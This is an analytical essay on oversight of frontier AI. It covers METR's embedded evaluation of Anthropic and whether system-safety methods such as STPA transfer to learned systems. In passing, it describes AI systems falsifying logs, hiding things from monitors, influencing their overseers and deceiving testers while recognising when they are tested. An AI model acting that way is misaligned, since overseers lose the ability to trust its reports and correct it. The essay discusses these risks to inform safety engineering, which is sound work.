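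In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says evaluators need expertise and must be independent, which rules out owning its shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

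Three weeks later, METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research showed what that condition meant in practice. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but it means outside scientists have to trust METR's judgement, which is what Cotra hoped to avoid.

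Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic can also withdraw the authority it has granted METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR has criticised Anthropic publicly in its reviews, so the social ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because nothing obliges Anthropic to act on what METR finds.

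The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises as well. In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cited this pledge when it announced METR's access. The auditors will have little to audit against, because the industry has no shared technical standards for managing the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra thinks the industry still lacks the basic knowledge needed to discuss such standards.

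## Do established safety disciplines already have what is needed?

Cotra thinks the AI industry lacks basic knowledge, but others think it has neglected knowledge that older industries already have. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering fields. He described the wholesale rejection of those practices as one of the dumbest mistakes a group of very smart people had ever made. A year later he called for a proper specification of how AI should behave, with hundreds of pages on specific behaviours and acceptable errors in each area of use. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, quotes both statements in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* and explains why he disagrees.

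An insulin pump in which a trained model chooses the doses could harm a patient in at least four ways. The model could miscalculate a dose, which is a component error. The patient could take a dose by hand just as the model orders one, and the two sensible doses could interact to make a dangerous one. An attacker could send the pump false blood sugar readings. Or the developers could have given the model the wrong aim by rewarding it only for its daytime results, in which case it might have learned to let blood sugar fall dangerously at night. Achiam's claim holds for the pump only if existing methods can deal with all four.

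### What developers may have neglected

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's book to AI. Dobbe argues that AI safety research has concentrated on models, data and rewards, and paid too little attention to the people and institutions around them. His example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. If officers already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests will become training data for the next version. Engineers can adjust the predictions until they pass a statistical test of fairness, but no test of the model alone will reveal this hazard, because it comes from the interaction between the police and the model.

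Dobbe also discusses a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the road. Tesla pointed out that the driver had not noticed the white trailer against the bright sky either. The NTSB found that the car's vision system was not designed to recognise a crossing lorry, and that the car let its driver stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe proposes a constraint on the whole system, under which Tesla should either ensure the car can detect such a lorry or limit the vision system to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard.

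Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell into debt and lost their homes. In Leveson's theory, anything that controls a process needs a way to act, a way to observe the results, a model of the process and a goal that includes safety limits. Dobbe argues that the Dutch system acted on illegitimate information, had no safeguards and did not represent what a false accusation does to a family. A more accurate classifier would have led to fewer false accusations, but each one would have done just as much harm.

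In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf objects to how AI researchers use the word "safety". Khlaaf classes alignment as an ordinary system requirement. Safety engineers also have to consider harm that a system causes by doing what it was meant to do, as when a delivery robot injures pedestrians by delivering parcels as fast as its owners want.

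Khlaaf is equally critical of researchers who borrow the wrong tools, such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers using FMEA list the ways each part could fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The method suits hardware, whose random failures engineers can measure. A trained model's mistakes are mostly systematic, so a likelihood score for the pump's model would depend on how often patients meet the conditions that trigger a mistake. FMEA also misses the double dose because no part fails. Khlaaf recommends using methods that cover the whole system and stating an operational design domain, even for general-purpose models.

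Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West later extended this criticism to military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while weakening its content. In cybersecurity, for example, a red-teaming exercise tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. AI developers use the term for attempts to get harmful output from a model, usually without a particular application in mind.

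Khlaaf and West's main complaint is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and let society choose the limit. A safety case then shows that a system meets the limit. Khlaaf and West say that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using the safety case to set the limit. They also object to companies' promises that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because the companies neither quantify the promise nor define its terms. By contrast, a protective system at the strictest of the usual four safety levels may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

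The complaint about limits is strong. When Anthropic describes the risk from misalignment as "low", for instance, the public has no figure to accept or reject. But Khlaaf and West also dismiss concerns about AI systems acting on their own as speculative, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has made that part of their argument out of date. Khlaaf is right that an aligned system can still be unsafe, but a wrong aim can also cause harm, and engineers have to count it as a hazard.

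### Leveson's hazard analysis

Dobbe and Khlaaf favour methods that start from the whole system. One such method is Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps, which engineers repeat as the design changes. For the insulin pump, the steps would go roughly as follows.

1. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Injury to the patient is a loss. Having more insulin in the body than the patient needs is a hazard.
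2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The model sends doses to the pump, and a sensor sends blood sugar readings back. The patient can add a dose by hand, the doctor sets limits, and the manufacturer updates the model.
3. They go through each command and work out when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. A dose from the model is unsafe if the patient has just taken one by hand.
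4. They look for the causes of each unsafe command and write requirements to prevent them. If the model has no way of knowing about doses taken by hand, the pump must report them. The engineers might also make the pump refuse to exceed a maximum amount per hour.

The engineers can do most of this work before training the model, and nobody has to estimate how often patients take a second dose. The same procedure would probably have exposed the danger at the English chemical reactor, because "leave the cooling water as it is" is an unsafe command just after catalyst has gone in.

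### What the method found in learned systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three real uses of machine learning. The first was a simple statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second was a Canadian project to control insulin doses by reinforcement learning, and the third was the use of image generators by video storyboard artists. The researchers analysed several stages of each case, such as preparing the data, building the model and using it, and drew nine control diagrams in total.

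The sepsis model is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis. The analysis showed that the team preparing the data could include measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion. The model could then do well in tests by detecting what doctors already suspected, but it would give no early warning in use. The researchers also noted that a doctor who does not understand the reason for an alarm might order the wrong test. For the image generators, they found that developers often use data collected earlier by another team and have no way to report problems to that team. Developers may also have too little time before a launch to meet the safety requirements.

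Engineers could easily miss these hazards if they looked only at accuracy. The method needed few changes, mainly a wider list of losses that included privacy, creativity and reputation. This is good evidence that STPA works on learned systems, though not that it makes them safer. The researchers did not compare STPA with another method or check later whether anyone prevented the harms. They wrote a guide for people with no training in system safety, but only four people had tried an early draft.

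They also found a limit to STPA, which requires analysts to draw a boundary around the parts of a system that somebody can control. Developers choose a model's design and training data but "do not have control over" what it learns, so it is hard to draw a useful boundary around the model itself.

For the pump, that may not matter much. The model can issue only one kind of command, a dose, and engineers can work through the ways a dose could be unsafe without knowing why the model would give it. The hourly maximum limits an excessive dose whether it results from a wrong aim or a miscalculation. An agent that can write and run any program can issue an unlimited number of commands, and the safety of most of them depends on the circumstances. Engineers can still analyse broad classes of action, such as sending data outside the company, but they cannot work through everything the agent might do,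 so safety depends more on what the agent is trying to achieve.

Accounting for attacks takes some additional work. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey of earlier research, reports that STPA can be applied directly to such systems but that many researchers prefer to combine it with other techniques. One is STPA-Sec, a security version that engineers have used in aviation. Engineers using it on the pump would ask who could forge a sensor reading as well as how the sensor could break.

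### An attempt to analyse loss of control

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) brought Leveson's method closer to the concerns of alignment researchers. In Leveson's theory, every accident involves a loss of control, meaning that the system was no longer kept within its safety limits. Barrett and colleagues therefore thought her method might help organize the many meanings of "losing control of AI", which range from a sudden escape to a gradual dependence on machines.

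They divided a simple control loop into a controller, the process it controls, the sensors and the parts that carry out commands. For each part, they listed ways the characteristics of AI could make control fail, then turned the list into prompts for safety staff. They demonstrated the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages. Like Leveson, they stress that a system can become dangerous without any component failing.

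Barrett and colleagues say they considered only systems already in operation and did not fully address groups of agents or systems that modify their own training. They did not try to solve alignment, and they call it an open question whether their approach would work for AI as capable as people or more so. Their prompts could help an agency notice that nobody reads its monitoring agents' logs, but would not help it find out whether an agent has learned to hide things from the people who read them.

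### Do practitioners use these methods?

A safety method can prevent accidents only if people have time to use it. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022 for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). The participants, whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning, were 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. The interviewer asked them how they currently managed risks, then introduced STPA and FMEA and asked how they might use these methods.

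The interviews suggested that both methods could give structure to reviews that were often disjointed and inconsistent, but also revealed serious difficulties in fitting them into the industry's fast pace. Rismani and colleagues cite a smaller, less encouraging study, in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. They found that teams had little incentive to use the tools, worked too fast and underestimated the effort a robust system takes.

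This evidence is limited and getting old. The 30 interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT, recorded first impressions rather than experience, and included hardly anyone who builds models. They cannot show how common hazard analysis is at AI companies today. The case studies on sepsis, insulin and images support a more favourable conclusion than Martelaro's, but researchers with no product to launch did those analyses. Both results could be right if STPA suits machine learning but not the way companies currently develop it.

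That would partly support Achiam, since neglect would be a large part of the problem. It would also mean that publishing more guides is unlikely to solve it. Someone at the company needs the authority to delay a launch until the analysis is finished, and enough knowledge of both fields to do the analysis properly.

### The case for a merged profession

The National Academies committee thinks such people need a discipline of their own. Its report compares the best accuracy on the ImageNet photographs, 97%, with a common target for safety-critical systems, one error in a billion. Taken literally, the image classifier's error rate is 30 million times too high. The comparison is loose, because accuracy is measured per photograph and the target is often set per hour of operation, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap that size.

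The committee does not expect better training alone to close the gap, so engineers also need safeguards. For example, an insulin pump could fall back on a fixed schedule whenever the model's confidence in a dose is below a threshold. To set that threshold, an engineer has to know how dangerous a wrong dose is and how far to trust a reported confidence of 99%.

At a webinar, George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, described a deeper conflict between safety engineers, who restrict where a system may operate until they can make it safe there, and machine-learning researchers, who want a model that works everywhere. He said that bringing these two philosophies together "will require a new engineering discipline" and a scientific community that understands both (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

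Khlaaf's criticisms unintentionally give the committee some support. She says that AI researchers misuse methods such as FMEA because they work apart from safety engineers, who leave much of their knowledge unwritten. If so, telling AI developers to adopt existing practice will lead to more misuse unless they work with people who understand where each method applies.

The committee's research agenda has ten gaps, several of which concern problems described earlier, such as specifying data and finding spurious correlations. One of the newer ideas is a different kind of public test. Today's benchmarks mostly report average accuracy. The National Academies committee wants test collections that divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm an error would do in each. If *P*(*s*) is how often scenario *s* occurs, *e*(*s*) the model's error rate there and *h*(*s*) the harm per error, developers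 would have to show that

*P*(*s*₁) × *e*(*s*₁) × *h*(*s*₁) + *P*(*s*₂) × *e*(*s*₂) × *h*(*s*₂) + … ≤ tolerable risk

for a whole range of possible values of *P*, because nobody knows exactly how often each scenario will occur.

Suppose the pump's model makes a mistake on 0.1% of ordinary days and 5% of days when the patient is ill, and a mistake on a sick day does 20 times as much harm. If a mistake on an ordinary day counts as 1 unit of harm, the risk per day is about 0.011 for patients who are ill on 1% of days and about 0.101 for those who are ill on 10%. With a tolerance of 0.02, the pump would be acceptable for the first group but not the second. An average taken over mostly healthy volunteers would not show this difference.

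Another gap is that engineers have no general way to express or calibrate their uncertainty about complex predictions, such as the paths of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian near a self-driving car. For a simpler task such as labelling a photograph, existing methods can produce a short list of labels that contains the right one 99% of the time. Engineers also know little about testing complete systems in use. Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied performance in expected conditions. They have done some work on slightly unfamiliar conditions and very little on how a system recovers from something nobody predicted.

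The committee recommends graduate courses that combine the design of learned systems with system safety, security and cooperation between people and machines. Frueh reports that committee member Jonathan How of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said at the webinar that companies should also retrain the engineers they already employ. The committee wants an independent body to investigate incidents, including near misses, and wants developers to correct the causes in systems already in use. The investigations would give the new profession an accident record similar to the one aviation engineers learn from.

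Graduates of such a course could measure the errors of the insulin pump's model, find the double dose and protect the sensor. They would be less prepared to deal with wrong aims. The agenda includes research on a related problem, models that get right answers for bad reasons, but the committee did not focus on chatbots. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, covers a wider range of systems and calls for new theory as well as new methods and tools. It notes that safety is less well defined for a chatbot than for a robot, and depends more on the context.

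### The specification that nobody can write

Byrnes worked from 2015 to 2021 as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He did early design studies rather than the high-reliability work itself, but he saw how his colleagues did it. In his essay, he says they knew from the start exactly what a device had to do and in what conditions. For example, a sensor might have to report a quantity every few milliseconds with noise within a stated limit.

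They also understood how the device worked well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They collected large amounts of test data to compare with those predictions, because even when the device passed a test, a mismatch could reveal something they had not thought of. The team could not test the solar probe's sensor in the sun's atmosphere, yet it worked there the first time.

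Byrnes then imagines an AI system that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because Bezos and his employees had not yet invented it. An AI system that could do the same would be valuable because it did things nobody had specified. Byrnes concludes that Achiam's hundreds of pages could not describe what such a system should do at any given moment.

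Byrnes still considers the practices of high-reliability engineering the bare minimum for an AI system that could seize power, because the system would have to behave well the first time it had the chance, just as the sensor had to work on its first flight through the solar atmosphere. But the specification would presumably have to describe the system's motivation rather than its actions, and he says he does not know how to write one or test a system against it. He and Achiam want much the same rigour but disagree about whether anyone knows enough to apply it.

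Byrnes argues that specifying only what a system must not do, such as break the law, is not enough. A capable system that followed the letter of a list of prohibitions would find loopholes, however long the list. If developers could get it to follow the spirit of the list, they would need only one item, "Don't do bad things." Byrnes's conclusion that a long document would not help in either case goes too far for ordinary use. People who agree about the spirit of medical ethics still disagree about cases, and a written policy can settle what a hospital's assistant should do when a teenager asks for confidential advice. But Byrnes is right that a policy does not show that the model will follow it.

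### Replies from engineers

Several people who replied to Byrnes's essay defended parts of the established approach. One pointed out that writing long specifications is already a large part of safety work on chatbots, and that sceptics will trust this experience more than an abstract argument about future systems. Another suggested aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate on a single kind of request. This commenter argued that vehicle engineers do useful work even though they don't solve every problem that cars cause for society.

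Byrnes compared the proposal for narrow tasks to a plan for testing cars on a warm, dry indoor track. A car that is 99.99% reliable there might still fail at high speed in cold rain, and engineers can't predict how it will behave in the rain unless they test it there or understand how it works. The comparison is fair for an AI system that will operate in conditions nobody can safely test, but not for one used only in the conditions it was tested in. Many useful systems could be limited in this way. For example, a program that only searches for mathematical proofs can have its proofs checked and run without access to the outside world.

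Another commenter brought up Leveson, whose methods require engineers to specify only the outcomes they want to avoid and the states that could lead to them, not everything a system does. If lightning would destroy a device, they design the system so that the device is never outside in a thunderstorm. This is a better answer to Byrnes than a list of prohibitions, because something other than the device can keep it indoors.

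How far this answer applies depends on who or what enforces the limit. Engineers can block an agent's network connection without understanding its motives, which is the approach behind Bloomfield and Rushby's guards. To stop the AI founder from misleading its investors, engineers would have to rely largely on the model itself, because hardly anything simpler could recognise a misleading business plan. Established methods can identify both limits, but they provide a way to enforce only the one on network access.

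Another reply was that a company would run many copies of a system and could use them for redundancy. If 99.9% of the copies were aligned, they could watch the rest, much as an institution can be reliable even though its people are not. But this works only if the copies misbehave independently. Copies of one model have the same weights, so a rare situation could make them all misbehave at once, and cheating can also spread from one agent to another.

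### Can systems theory help with a single network?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who read Leveson's book on Achiam's recommendation, found it convincing about society's response to AI but much less useful for alignment. Leveson's theory applies to systems with several levels, where each level constrains the one below. For example, a regulator constrains a company, its managers constrain the engineers, and the engineers constrain a machine. Alignment researchers often work on a single neural network, and Shah doubts that the theory offers much there.

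A network does have something like levels. In an image classifier, some units respond to edges, and later units combine these into something like a dog's face. But Shah pointed out that researchers lack a language for describing such levels in advanced systems and have no methods for controlling the middle ones. For the most part, they can adjust only the incentives the whole network receives in training. This matches what Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found when they tried to draw a boundary around a model.

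Shah sees alignment as a component that systems engineers would want. If researchers could enforce the constraint that an AI system tries to do what its operator wants, society could build other safety constraints on top of it. On this view, engineers can use Leveson's methods to find where a system needs a trustworthy component, but alignment research has to supply it.

A former risk modeller at AISI is more optimistic about the theory but sees a different difficulty. In a 2026 essay that borrows the title of Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, the modeller recommends checking whether every level of control can sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act. For example, a company relies mainly on logs to sense what its agents do, so false logs would leave it unable to control them.

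In most of the industries where Leveson's methods developed, the system being controlled cannot deliberately undermine its controls. A chemical reactor, for example, cannot edit its own logs or influence its regulator. A capable AI system could in principle interfere at any level of control, including by influencing the people who are supposed to oversee it, so the analysis must also address security. Engineers can still use Leveson's diagrams to find weak points, but they can no longer assume that unsafe commands have accidental causes.

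### What a refinery would do

Some safety engineers think their field already clearly advises against building a system that nobody understands well enough. One of them, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, makes this argument in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), part of a series of personal essays from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A well-run American refinery routinely accepts, very roughly, at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that any single hazard will kill one person. If it cannot reduce a much larger risk even temporarily, it may shut down entirely.

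The engineer compares this with a 2023 survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. One of them, Arthur Compton, decided he would leave the project if the probability was above three in a million. Even the lower survey figure is almost 17,000 times that threshold.

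The comparison has weaknesses, some of which the engineer acknowledges. The survey collected opinions about a whole field, while a refinery's figures are for one plant in one year. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of AI. Compton's colleagues could calculate the danger because they understood the physics, but nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AI. The engineer accepts that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people.

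In a mature industry, though, a company that cannot show that a plant is safe enough does not start it. Established practice therefore supports a less comfortable conclusion than Achiam's. Developers who followed it strictly might have to stop short of the most capable systems until someone developed the understanding that Byrnes says is missing.

The engineer also distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. Evident failures can be dangerous too, but people can usually find and repair them. An AI system that is caught deceiving its testers is an evident failure. If developers then train it to pass the same tests, they may only hide the failure, just as penalising detected cheats can strengthen the undetected ones. Refinery staff check for hidden failures by regularly operating the valves needed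 only in emergencies, but developers have no equivalent check for a model that can tell when it is being tested.
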